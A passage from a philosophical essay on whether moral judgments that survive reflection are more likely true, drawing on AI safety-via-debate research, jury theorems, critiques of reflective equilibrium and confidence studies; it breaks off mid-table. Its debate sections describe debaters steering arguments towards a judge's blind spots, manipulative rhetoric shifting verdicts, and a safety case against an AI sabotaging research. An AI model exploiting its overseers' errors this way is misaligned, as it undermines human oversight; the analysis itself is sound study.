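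The verdict depends on the judge getting that last division right. A judge who was certain that 91 is prime would find for Alice. The theorem doesn't cover such a judge, because it lets the designer choose the judge, and the proof uses one that never makes a mistake at the final step. A human judge already has beliefs that the designer did not choose. Irving and colleagues conclude from the theorem that debate should work well when judges perform above some threshold, and that the question is whether people do. But a theorem about a judge who makes no mistakes doesn't show how many mistakes a judge can make before debate stops working well.

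The theorem also assumes extremely capable debaters. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that Bob must find which of Alice's subproblems contains the error, and that this may take much more computation than Alice needed to produce them. This is no obstacle if both debaters can solve any problem in PSPACE, but real systems cannot.

### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, turned to the judge. They first proposed that the correct answer to a question about a person's values is the one she would give if she had help avoiding her biases, all the knowledge in the world, and unlimited time to think. On their account, an AI system is aligned with her if it gives that answer. They called this state reflective equilibrium, although they kept only Rawls's idea of a final state and said nothing about adjusting principles and judgments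 to each other.

For values, this definition comes close to the constitutive view, so a settled verdict on the lottery would be evidence of what the woman would think after unlimited reflection. Irving and Askell set aside whether any action is good in a further, objective sense, because nobody can yet train a system on that. They are unsure whether reflective equilibrium is a well-defined idea for real people, and they expect that individuals and cultures who reach it will still disagree.

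Debate also doesn't help to tell a bias from a value. Ideal reflection would clearly remove the stubborn judge's belief about passports. But if no argument changes her conviction that age is irrelevant to who gets the bed, the system's designers still don't know whether to correct for that conviction or teach it to the system.

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who adjusts when someone points out the bias may end up with unbiased debates, because an honest agent has a reason to point it out. But if a judge welcomes statements that confirm her bias, the agent that supplies them will win, and she may end up worse off than if she had answered alone. They infer that debate may work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for judges below it.

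A toy calculation produces such a threshold. Suppose that in each exchange a liar chooses between two attacks and an honest debater then chooses between two replies. The judge assesses only the last reply. She is right about any given reply with probability *q*, her errors are independent, and both debaters know in advance how she would rule on each one. The honest debater fails on one attack only if both of his replies would fail, so he survives it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)². He has to be able to survive either attack, which makes his chance of winning a single exchange

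(1 − (1 − *q*)²)².

For longer debates, the result goes back into the formula as the new *q*. After three exchanges, a judge who judges 60% of replies correctly reaches the truth about 95% of the time, while one who judges 30% correctly reaches it only 14% of the time. More debate makes judges who start above about 38% more accurate and those who start below it less accurate, so it can have opposite effects on two judges of similar ability. This threshold rises to about 62% if the liar has the last word in each exchange.

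The argument depends heavily on the independence assumption, because the honest debater gains from a second reply only if the judge might accept it after rejecting the first. The judge with the false premise about passports rejects both replies for the same reason, so her general accuracy doesn't help the debater. Irving and Askell call their threshold an intuition and warn that it could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short of it on many.

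*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats this idea, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report roughly this kind of divide in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The divide may not be sharp, though, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra rebuttal could partly compensate for a weaker AI judge.

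Researchers can test whether a judge's verdicts are right only on questions whose answers they know and she does not. Irving and Askell recommend starting with these questions and moving towards questions about values, but they acknowledge that debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, where nobody can measure whether the judge was right.

### A safety case that assumes good judges

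By 2025, the judge's reliability had become an explicit assumption. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI system doing research inside the company will not sabotage it. Debate is meant to train the system to be honest. One step in the argument is that when both debaters play close to their best, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. This step assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough across the questions that people will actually have to judge.

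This premise fails in the passport example. Buhl and colleagues protect it by limiting their system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, where they expect people to have less systematic bias, and by excluding questions that involve value judgments. This restriction is sensible for a safety case, but it means the argument does not cover the lottery or other questions of the sort for which Irving and Askell needed reflective equilibrium. Even for the questions that remain, Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument from the sketch.

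The sketch relies on a newer version of the game, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduced to deal with obfuscated arguments. One agent breaks its case into smaller claims, and the other assigns a probability to each instead of having to find the mistake. The method needs a "stability assumption", which requires that small changes in these probabilities make little difference to the final answer. This is different from stability under reflection. If raising the probability of one small claim from 50% to 51% reverses the conclusion, the argument is unstable in this sense, even if the judge would never change her mind about it. Buhl and colleagues explain that the method then returns no answer, so this kind of instability makes it less useful but doesn't make it give a false one.

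### Errors that debaters can find

Some of a judge's mistakes are random, and asking again or asking more people will tend to remove them. Others are systematic, like the belief about passports, and a debater who discovers one can use it repeatedly. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers how a debate might tolerate systematic mistakes if the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones.

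He proposes letting the sceptical debater overrule the judge. One agent tries to prove a statement, and the other tries to defeat it and may replace the judge's answers with its own on up to a fraction ε of questions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the first agent can win only with an argument that would still succeed if the judge were wrong about any set of questions of that size. The case for Alaska would fail this test, because changing a single answer about passports is enough to defeat it. But some true conclusions would fail as well. A commenter on the post observed that the answers bearing on a particular claim may be a tiny share of all questions, so the sceptic might be able to replace all of them.

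How often a judge is right also depends on which questions one counts. A judge who is wrong about passports may still be right about 99% of what people usually ask her, because passports rarely come up. But debaters who know of her mistake will steer every argument about foreign travel towards it, and she may be wrong about most of the questions she has to decide at the end of such debates. As Irving notes, a low error rate on ordinary questions therefore does not make the debate safe.

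In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check the value of ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. The reply was that better-resourced teams can sometimes produce more accurate answers to compare with the judge's, and that otherwise developers might raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. The second method measures how much scepticism the system can work with, not how often people are wrong.

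Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk based on his work at the UK AI Security Institute, similarly argues that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric shifted people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. Voudouris proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy. Liu and colleagues cite his later paper with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), on the benefits and weaknesses of juries.

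A jury can help when its members make different mistakes. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if eleven jurors are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. Irving and Askell had already noted that a majority does worse than a single juror when jurors are usually wrong. Jurors with a good overall record may still be right less than half the time on questions where they share a bias, and a dishonest debater will look for those questions. Adding jurors who make the same mistakes achieves little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), going from one to five copies of a small AI judge raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

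The remedy therefore requires jurors whose mistakes have different causes. For the speed limit, researchers could look for such jurors by testing candidates on other road schemes whose effects are already known. For the lottery, they could measure how often jurors agree but not how often they are wrong together. Twelve people from Cardiff who all settle on drawing lots may have found the right answer independently, or they may have grown up with the same idea of fairness.

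## The view that stability shows only coherence

If the twelve people from Cardiff all grew up with the same idea of fairness, each could defend the lottery for years without contradicting themselves. Their steadiness would then show how well each person's beliefs fit together, but it might show nothing about hospitals. On the coherence-only view, the same is true of every stable moral verdict. Philosophers have offered four arguments for this view. Critics often treat them as one, but they rest on different premises, so a good answer to one can leave another unanswered.

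### Garbage in, garbage out

The oldest of these arguments is that reflection only rearranges what a person already believes. Richard Brandt, R. M. Hare and Peter Singer each made a version of it, and Knight collects their objections in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006). Brandt held that greater coherence makes a set of beliefs better justified only if some of them are credible for a reason other than their coherence, as reports of observation are. He thought nobody had given such a reason for moral convictions, and he asked, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" Knight takes a fiction to be an invented claim, which could still happen to be true. Hare suspected that the forces balanced in an equilibrium might be products of prejudice. Singer traced people's moral intuitions to discarded religions, warped ideas about sex, and customs that once helped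 a group survive.

The argument needs two premises. The first is that adjusting judgments to fit each other adds no information about whether they are correct. The second is that nobody has shown moral judgments to be reliable before they are adjusted. If both are true, a person's judgment may fit everything else she believes and still be no more likely to be correct than when she first made it.

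The danger is easiest to see where someone can check the answer. In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) discuss an example from Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett, in which a person's judgments lead him to adopt the gambler's fallacy as a rule. If he believes that a run of one colour makes the other due, his feeling that black is due after a run of red fits his principle, and narrow reflection gives him no reason to change either. Recording enough roulette spins would show that both are wrong.

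Agreement between judgments can still count for something if each judgment is worth something by itself. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false. Three witnesses, who have not spoken to one another and are each right with probability *r*, all say that it is true. The probability that they are right is

*r*³ / (*r*³ + (1 − *r*)³).

If *r* is 60%, this comes to 77%. If *r* is 50%, their agreement leaves the claim's probability at 50%, and if *r* is 40%, their agreement lowers it to 23%. Beisbart and Brun credit Nelson Goodman and Israel Scheffler with making the general point in the 1950s that coherence can increase the credibility beliefs already have but cannot create any.

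Agreement among one person's moral convictions is also weaker evidence of their truth than agreement among the three witnesses. The convictions come from the same upbringing, and they agree partly because the person revised them until they did. The witnesses' agreement would likewise be little evidence if they had rewritten their statements together.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium mostly respond that considered judgments have some initial credibility. Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, base this on phenomenal conservatism, the view that if something seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it until she finds a reason for doubt. For example, someone who seems to remember parking in the garage can reasonably believe that the car is there. When two judgments conflict, the stronger displaces the weaker, other things being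 equal, as a belief with a strength of 0.8 would displace a contrary belief with a strength of 0.6.

This gives the woman in Cardiff a principled place to begin, but it does the same for the resolute racist in Ellis and McBrayer's account of the objection. If his racist convictions are his strongest, he will revise his other convictions to fit them. The memory of the car also belongs to a class of beliefs with a good track record, since people usually find their cars where they remember leaving them. Nobody has a comparable record for moral judgments, because compiling one would require knowing the right answers.

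Knight's more unusual argument for initial credibility is that nobody can rule out that moral claims are true partly because people believe them. If there is some chance of this, a claim that someone believes after careful thought is slightly more likely to be true than a rival claim that has the same evidence otherwise but that nobody believes. The reasoning seems sound, but it equally supports the woman's verdict and the opposite verdict of the man in Toronto.

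Another reply is that every method fails if its inputs are systematically misleading. In the encyclopedia entry, Knight compares a person who starts with terrible moral views to a scientist whose commitment to creationism makes their findings unreasonable, even though they appear to have followed scientific procedure. People don't conclude from such cases that science is worthless. The comparison shows that science is vulnerable to bad inputs too, but scientists often have ways of discovering them. Anyone could discover the change in police recording that distorted the Welsh injury figures, whatever they thought about speed limits, while the woman has no such outside check on her conviction about age.

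Knight suggests dealing with prejudice by making the reflection much wider. A person should study how beliefs vary with upbringing, consider the views of people in other societies, and look for experiences that offset her own biases. For example, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women. Someone who discovers that she holds a view only because of an outdated religious doctrine will probably drop it. Knight admits that a prejudice could survive this process if its holder found a plausible rationalization. The objection itself does not establish how often the method fails, though simulations can test how well it removes bad starting judgments under stated assumptions.

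### A faultless route to an unreasonable verdict

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened the argument in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). According to Knight, their example is the judgment that killing at random is morally required.

Imagine a man who holds this judgment, which meets all of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment. He also believes, less firmly, that killing innocent people is wrong. Since the two conflict, he revises the second belief to make an exception for killers who pick their victims at random. He then studies rival moral theories and the arguments against his own. Every argument relies on a premise about the value of human life that he finds less convincing than his original judgment. His principles and judgments now fit together, he has made no mistake of fact or logic, and his judgment is stable.

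Brandt's objection is about whether the outcome is likely to be true, so a defender can reply that justification never guarantees truth. A juror who convicts someone because of an excellent forgery is wrong but not unreasonable. That reply doesn't work for the man's conclusion, which seems unreasonable as well as false. His case also doesn't depend on any theory about where moral judgments come from, whether religion, upbringing or evolution.

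If the man has followed the method perfectly and is still not justified, following the method is not enough to justify anyone. Something more must justify other people's equilibria, and the obvious candidate is that their starting judgments were reasonable. One could therefore admit only starting judgments that a person is already justified in holding, a restriction that Knight associates with Kelly and McGrath. But Ellis and McBrayer, stating the critics' case, note that with any such restriction, most of the important work is done before reflection starts.

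Most defenders reject the restriction because they want people to work out what counts as justified during reflection, not before it. Yuri Cath accepts the consequence that troubles Kelly and McGrath, which is that people whose initial beliefs differ radically from most people's may not be unreasonable in reaching a perverse equilibrium.

Scanlon has a better answer, in line with his reply to the charge of relativism. *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection* (Hayward 2017) quotes a passage in which he holds that the force of having reached equilibrium depends on the merits of the judgments a person makes along the way. On this view, the man followed all the right steps but judged badly at each, so his equilibrium justifies nothing. This deals with the example, but it requires an observer to assess the man's judgments one by one rather than rely on their having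 survived reflection.

The example shows only what could happen. Few people begin with a fixed belief in random killing, and someone whose initial judgments are mostly sensible could accept everything Kelly and McGrath say and still trust the result of her own reflection. An argument from evolution challenges that trust.

### Starting judgments that natural selection shaped

Singer had already used evolution against some moral intuitions. Many people object more strongly to pushing a large person off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than to diverting the trolley so that it kills someone else, although the same numbers are killed and saved. He attributed the difference to emotional responses that evolved long before anyone could kill by diverting a trolley, and he thought it had no moral importance. Folke Tersman replied that a person seeking wide equilibrium can add Singer's explanation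 to her background theories and revise the intuition. Singer also has to rely on at least one moral judgment himself, namely that it doesn't matter how long people have been able to kill in a particular way.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) extends the suspicion to evaluative judgments in general. She argues against realism, which she defines as the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. She first argues that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Across cultures, people tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should repay kindness, and that someone who harms others deliberately deserves to be shunned or punished. She adds that hardly anyone thinks that altruists deserve punishment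 or that being helped is a reason to hurt the helper, and that creatures with such attitudes would have left few descendants.

Street also cites chimpanzees, which seem to treat another chimpanzee's grooming or sharing of food as a reason to help it in return. She thinks selection acted on crude tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than on fully formed moral judgments, and that people later put these tendencies into words and began to question them. She describes her biological claims as speculative in detail but fairly secure in outline.

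A realist then has to explain how these pressures relate to independent truths about value. If they are unrelated, the attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce would match those truths only by an extraordinary coincidence, so most evaluative judgments are probably mistaken. The alternative is that grasping those truths helped our ancestors reproduce. Street rejects this as poor science, because parents who feel that they must feed their children will leave more descendants whether or not it is independently true that they must.

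People have reflected a great deal since then, and realists such as Derek Parfit and Scanlon regard that as a reason to trust our evaluative judgments. Street replies, in a passage Hayward quotes, that reflection uses some evaluative judgments to assess others, so a person who reflects is sorting through "contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

Evolutionary stories are easy to invent for both sides of the lottery case. A family that saved its 25-year-olds before its 80-year-olds would have left more descendants, and a habit of sharing equally helps people cooperate. If both stories are true, the woman is using one product of selection to correct another when her sense of equality overrides her preference for the young. She may reach a settled verdict that independent moral truth did not influence.

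Realists' most promising reply challenges the inference that moral judgments are *mostly* mistaken. Roger White argues that coincidences do happen and that people can believe in one if they have evidence for it. An unlikely event can also have a good explanation, as when a person catches a disease from a single low-risk exposure. Hayward, drawing on Justin Clarke-Doane, argues that the evolutionary story could itself explain how people came to have some true moral beliefs. Selection favoured altruism and cooperation, so if these are close to what morality requires, selection gave people some reliable moral tendencies.

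This explanation assumes that moral truth is roughly what people already take it to be. Hayward replies that trust in eyesight depends on a similar assumption, because evolution explains why eyes are reliable only if the world is broadly as it looks, rather than a simulation fed to brains in vats. This is a fair reply to someone who demands a proof that assumes nothing. But people can discover mistakes of eyesight by acting on them, as when they misjudge a step and stumble, whereas they may never discover that they have misjudged what old people are owed.

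Other realists object to different parts of Street's argument. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends a link between moral attitudes and moral facts, which Street dismisses as poor science, and argues that the three main objections to it fail. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a common response, that her argument would equally refute realism about reasons for *belief*. Few people would accept that what they have reason to believe depends on their attitudes, and Street's own case relies on reasons for believing in evolution. *Reason monolithism* (2023) concludes that Scanlon's form of realism escapes her dilemma because it does not need moral attitudes to track moral facts, although it faces a different version of the problem.

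These replies probably succeed against the claim that most moral judgments are false. They do much less to show that surviving reflection makes a judgment more reliable, which is the point Hayward takes up.

### A moral truth that might not fit together

Hayward's argument assumes only that people start with a mixture of true and false moral beliefs. Natural selection would have favored some attitudes that people now condemn, such as nepotism, and disfavored concern for global justice. Societies have also developed very different moralities. Unless an extreme relativism is true, some of these moralities are mistaken, and nobody has shown why their own society's should be the exception.

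Reflection would therefore have to separate the true beliefs from the false ones, and Hayward argues that we can't expect any of its usual techniques to do so. One technique is to look at one value from the standpoint of another and reject it if it looks bad. But a correct value may look bad from the standpoint of another correct one. For example, favouring one's own children seems regrettable from the standpoint of impartial justice, though most people accept both values.

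She can also remove contradictions, which gets rid of errors because two contradictory claims cannot both be true. But moral beliefs contradict each other less often than people suppose. "There is a reason to do the most good" and "there is a reason not to lie" can both be true even when a lie would do the most good. Her beliefs would contradict each other only if she held something much stronger, such as that there is never any reason to lie.

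That leaves the search for simple principles that explain many cases and reconcile conflicting judgments. Hayward sees no reason to expect an independent moral truth to be simple, systematic or free of conflict. Scientists can at least appeal to the past success of simple theories, although philosophers disagree about how far simplicity indicates truth even in science, and success in physics is not evidence about ethics. A philosopher who insists that moral truth must be coherent may be relying on one more belief with the same doubtful origins as the rest, and it would be easier to give up that belief than to revise all the others to fit it.

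This argument applies even to someone who starts out right. Suppose the woman correctly believes that the patients' equal claims are a reason to draw lots, and that the younger patient has had fewer years of life, which is a reason to choose that patient. Suppose also that neither reason always outweighs the other. She finds the conflict uncomfortable, and after a week's thought she decides that age never gives a hospital any reason to prefer one patient. Her position is now simpler and more coherent, but she has replaced a true belief with a false one. It is probably also more stable, because she no longer holds any belief that counts against the lottery.

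The argument is weaker when applied to overall verdicts than to reasons. The hospital cannot be both required to give the bed to the younger patient and permitted to draw lots, so someone who believes both has made a mistake. Hayward allows that there may always be a single thing a person ought to do, all things considered, though many philosophers disagree. Checking for consistency can therefore reveal an error in the lottery case, but it cannot show which verdict to drop.

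A realist can also point out that careful people do more than make their beliefs coherent. Hayward's conclusion is about reflection that consists only of reasoning from a starting set of judgments. If the woman spends her week learning how patients live after intensive care, or listening to the families of people who were refused a bed, she adds to that set. The new information may well correct factual assumptions behind her verdict. Hayward could still ask why the woman's moral reaction to it should be any more reliable than her earlier ones, and a realist has no easy answer.

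The argument also doesn't apply to every view of moral truth. Hayward directs it at non-naturalist realism, which holds that moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks and cannot cause anything. It does not threaten the constitutive view, on which there is no independent truth for reflection to miss. Hayward takes people's attachment to coherent moral views as a sign that they want something other than independent truth, such as principles that are useful, easy to agree on or acceptable to reason.

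### Justification tied to understanding

Beisbart and Brun respond to the critics by working through eight standard objections and looking for one version of reflective equilibrium that can withstand them all. On their account, the beliefs a person commits herself to must agree with her theory and with her background theories. The theory must also serve her epistemic goals, which may include accuracy, wide scope, simplicity and, in ethics, definite guidance that people can apply. In her final commitments, she must respect the ones she started with, at least enough not to change the subject. A theory on which promises have no force, for example, is not really a theory of promises. Some of her commitments must also be credible independently of how well they fit with the others.

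This last condition makes independent credibility necessary, though never sufficient, so the account is not a form of coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by their fit alone. The account does not need intuitions either. A commitment can come from perception, memory, testimony or an earlier theory, and an intuition that a person considers false does not count as one of her commitments. She uses theories about each source to decide how far to trust it. She can therefore investigate Singer's doubts about moral intuitions as part of reflection, rather than treat them as a reason to abandon it.

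The rebuilt method handles the believer in random killing fairly well. His position is justified only if some of his commitments have independent credibility, and Beisbart and Brun can say that none do. But they leave it to other theories to determine which commitments are credible, and to future formal work to determine how much credibility an equilibrium needs. They also assume that ordinary people can judge credibility reasonably well, an assumption they think everyone except a sceptic has to accept.

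In ethics, that assumption is itself in dispute. Hayward gives the example of a medieval samurai, who would find claims about honour most plausible. If he reasoned only from those, he might discard correct altruistic beliefs. Hayward trusts the sense of plausibility more in mathematics, because false moral beliefs may often have helped our ancestors survive, while it is hard to think of false mathematical beliefs that would have.

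Beisbart and Brun concede more about truth than many defenders of reflective equilibrium would. They hold that it provides the kind of justification that goes with *understanding* a subject by means of a theory, and that this doesn't have to make truth more likely. Simplicity and scope can be valuable in themselves, even if they sometimes conflict with accuracy. A superseded scientific theory, for instance, can still give some understanding of its subject. They could have argued instead that simplicity helps people find the truth because simple theories are easier to test, but that would be little help with the lottery, where nobody can run an independent test.

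This answers Hayward's challenge, because someone who values simplicity for its own sake need not suppose that moral truth is simple. It also identifies something worthwhile that reflection can achieve. A woman who has gone through the process can explain why she would draw lots only between patients with equal prospects, and she can extend her view to a new case, such as two patients who need the same ventilator. Someone who has only repeated the verdict for a month may be unable to do either. But neither ability shows that it is permissible for the hospital to draw lots, and a well-prepared opponent in Toronto could have both.

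### What each argument would take away

If Brandt is right, the stability of the woman's verdict on the lottery supports it only as far as the judgments behind it are reliable. Thinking for another month would not help her, but evidence that those judgments were reliable would give the stability some weight. If Kelly and McGrath are right, she also cannot cite the care she took as proof that her verdict is reasonable, although it might be reasonable if she began from sensible judgments.

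Street's argument would be far more damaging to her, because it discredits everyone's starting judgments at once, so she could consult nobody better placed to judge. It does so only if moral truth is independent of people's attitudes. None of these arguments does much to weaken her verdict on the speed limit, because collision records have the independent credibility that Brandt demanded, and she can use them to correct her convictions about drivers.

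Unlike the other three arguments, Hayward's applies directly to a judgment's survival under reflection. Her verdict on the lottery may have had some credibility on the first day, but if Hayward is right, it gained no more by lasting the week. She should then trust it on the following Monday exactly as much as she did at the start, and perhaps less if she kept it by giving up a true belief that conflicted with it.

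## When stability is statistical evidence of truth

Hayward's claim that the woman's verdict gained nothing by lasting the week depends on how likely a week of reflection was to make her drop the verdict if it was correct, and how likely if it was mistaken. If the two probabilities are equal, her still holding the verdict is no evidence either way. Nobody can measure these probabilities for a verdict on the lottery, but researchers can measure them for questions with known answers and then calculate how much evidence stability provides.

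### What reflection spoils and what it repairs

Suppose people answer a large set of yes-or-no questions, reflect, and answer again. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are correct, *a* the chance that reflection spoils a correct answer, and *b* the chance that it repairs a mistaken one. Then a share *p*(1 − *a*) of all the answers are correct and unchanged, and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) are mistaken and unchanged. Among the unchanged answers, the share that are correct is

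*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)].

This is greater than *p* only if *b* is greater than *a*. The reason is easier to see with odds. Before reflection, the odds that an answer is correct are *p* to 1 − *p*. Learning that the answer survived multiplies those odds by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*), which is more than 1 exactly when reflection repairs a mistaken answer more often than it spoils a correct one. Stability is then *diagnostic*, meaning that correct judgments are more likely than mistaken ones to show it. (If a question has more than two possible answers, *b* has to be the chance that reflection dislodges a mistaken answer, even if the replacement is also wrong.)

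In each row of this table, 60% of the first answers are correct.

| Correct answers spoiled (*a*) | Mistaken answers repaired (*b*) | Answers unchanged | Correct among the unchanged | Correct among all second answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 85% | 67% | 69% |
| 5% | 5% | 95% | 60% | 59% |
| 20% | 5% | 86% | 56% | 50% |

An observer who knew only that people kept about 85% of their answers could not tell whether to trust those answers more or less. The highest rate of stability, 95%, is not evidence for or against the truth of the answers.

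Stability is also weak evidence when reflection seldom changes anyone's mind. Suppose 60% of initial answers are correct, and reflection never changes a correct answer but fixes only 5% of mistaken ones. The answers that remain unchanged are then correct 61% of the time. Stanley and colleagues found that people who considered opposing reasons rarely reversed a moral decision. Keeping a decision after that exercise could not have been strong evidence that it was correct, unless few decisions were mistaken to begin with and most reversals were of mistaken ones.

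With the figures in the top row, reflection corrects 12 of every hundred answers and spoils 3, so 80% of the changed answers are now correct, compared with 67% of the unchanged ones. A person in that position should trust an answer more if it survives reflection, and should trust an answer she has just switched to even more.

Stability can be diagnostic even when reflection lowers overall accuracy. If people start out 90% correct and *a* and *b* are again 5% and 30%, reflection changes 4.5 of every hundred answers from right to wrong and only 3 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls to 88.5%, although 92% of the unchanged answers are correct. People who are already good at a task have more correct answers to lose by rethinking them.

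Estimating *a* and *b* requires knowing which answers were right. The woman in Cardiff could roughly estimate hers for the speed limit by judging a few dozen older road schemes whose effects researchers have since established, reflecting for a week, and judging them again. The figures would depend on how she spent the week. Reading collision records would probably raise *b* a lot, while sleeping on the question might leave both chances close to zero. She can't run this test for the lottery because she has no set of similar questions with known answers.

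### Why repetition can disappoint

If one round of reflection helps, five should help more. Under the conditions in the top row of the table, and if the rounds are independent, about 53% of answers stay the same through all five rounds, and 87% of those are correct. Mistaken answers drop out quickly because each has a 30% chance of being corrected in every round.

In practice, repeated reflection often repairs fewer mistakes. The judge who was convinced that no passport arrives in less than six weeks would have kept that belief through any number of rounds. Suppose half of all mistaken answers, like hers, can never be repaired, while the other half have a 60% chance of repair in each round. The average chance of repair in the first round is still 30%, so an observer who watched only that round would notice no difference. But after five rounds, only 70% of the surviving answers are correct.

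With more rounds, the share of correct answers among the survivors peaks at 71% after the third and then declines, because nearly all the repairable mistakes are gone while each round still spoils 5% of the correct answers. By the fourteenth round it has fallen to 59%, lower than before anyone reflected. The decline would stop sooner if reflection could not change some of the correct answers either. In the long run, only answers that this kind of reflection cannot change remain, and the share of them that are correct is the same as it was at the beginning.

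So a person who has already gone over a question several times has more to gain from a different kind of test than from going over it again. The judge, for example, needed to meet someone who had received a passport in two weeks.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists who design tests have long distinguished reliability from validity. Lane explains in *Measurement* that a test is reliable if it gives about the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In classical test theory, each score is the sum of a true score and a random error, and reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the true scores.

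A test's reliability limits its validity. Scores correlate with people's true scores at the square root of the reliability, and they cannot correlate more strongly with anything else. A test with a reliability of 0.81 can therefore correlate at most 0.90 with whatever it is meant to predict. Trafimow (2019), in *Drawing Conclusions about Reliability Without Measuring It*, calls this upper limit a truism. The theory sets no corresponding lower limit. An employer who assessed applicants' honesty by measuring their height would get almost identical results every time and learn nothing about honesty.

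The term "true score" can mislead because it means the average that a person's scores would approach over many repetitions, whether or not that average is accurate. If a teacher always gives extra marks for neat handwriting, those marks are part of the true score, and only day-to-day variation in the teacher's marking counts as error.

A similar limit applies to yes-or-no judgments. Someone who answers the same question differently on two occasions must have been wrong once, provided the question has a correct answer that hasn't changed. If she changes 20% of her answers, her average accuracy over the two occasions must be between 10% and 90%. Even someone who rarely changes her answers could be wrong nearly all the time.

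### Five jurors and five days

A person who thinks about a question on five days and adopts her most frequent answer is a little like a jury of five that decides by majority. If each vote is right with probability *q*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least three of the five are right is

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

When *q* is 0.7, the majority is right 84% of the time, so taking the majority removes nearly half of the errors. When *q* is 0.3, the majority is right only 16% of the time, and the same procedure removes nearly half of the correct answers.

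The comparison makes the single thinker look more reliable than she is, because her five answers are not independent. Even real jurors' votes are seldom independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against supposing that votes are statistically independent just because no voter influenced another. A secret ballot prevents jurors from copying each other, but they have all heard the same witnesses, share a language and many assumptions, and may be sitting in the same hot room. If one juror is wrong, the others are more likely to have been misled too.

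One can try to restore independence by considering only cases that share the same common causes, such as trials with one particular set of witnesses. Within such a group, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent. But some groups will consist of trials in which an honest-looking witness lied, and in those most jurors will probably be wrong. The encyclopedia entry describes this as a fundamental tension, because holding more of the common causes fixed makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that each juror is right more than half the time.

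One woman's judgments on five different days have far more in common than the judgments of five jurors. She has the same upbringing and memories each day and, unless she looks something up, the same evidence. Thinking again will tend to remove mistakes caused by tiredness or a passing mood, and bring her closer to whatever answer her existing evidence and assumptions support. If that evidence and those assumptions are misleading, her answers will become more consistent and less accurate.

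### Why people repeat the common answer

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes that a person choosing between two answers holds something close to a jury vote in her head. She brings to mind perhaps seven considerations from a much larger pool and gives the answer that most of them favour. The more they agree, the more confident she feels. If she draws seven and 70% of the pool favours one answer, she will choose that answer about 87% of the time. Asked again next week, she will probably choose it again, because she draws from the same pool. People with similar experience share much of the pool, so they will mostly choose it too, and all of this holds whether or not the answer is right.

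In one of the studies behind the model, 41 people answered 105 general-knowledge questions twice. On average, the answers a person later repeated matched those of 60% of the other participants, compared with 50% for the answers she later changed. Confidence also predicted stability well. People repeated 95% of the first answers they were more confident about and 74% of the less confident half.

The relation between confidence and correctness depended on the question. When most participants answered a question correctly, people were more confident in their correct answers, with an average correlation of 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1. When most answered incorrectly, the correlation was −0.24, so people were more confident in their wrong answers. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, had called this the consensuality principle, because confidence follows the answer that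 most people give.

The reversal extends beyond trivia. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports it in all 16 of the experiments it brings together, on subjects that included memory for words, the lengths of lines and the meanings of foreign words. A clear example from geography is that people tend to think Lima is west of Miami, presumably because they picture South America directly below North America. Lima is slightly east of Miami. Someone who consults her mental map every day for a month will probably place Lima to the west every time and feel sure of it.

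These studies compared confidence with correctness, or one answer with a later one. Bajšanski and Žauhar (2019), in *The Relationship between Consistency and Consensuality in Syllogistic Reasoning*, recorded the two rates used in the formula: how often rethinking changed correct answers and how often it changed mistaken ones. They asked 70 psychology students in Croatia whether the conclusions of 24 syllogisms followed from their premises. The students gave the first answer that came to mind, then saw the same problem again with unlimited time to think. An earlier study had identified some syllogisms that most people get right, some that most people get wrong, and some on which people divide about equally. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

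| Type of syllogism | Correct at first | Correct answers spoiled (*a*) | Mistaken answers repaired (*b*) | Answers unchanged | Correct among the unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 72% | 13% | 46% | 78% | 80% |
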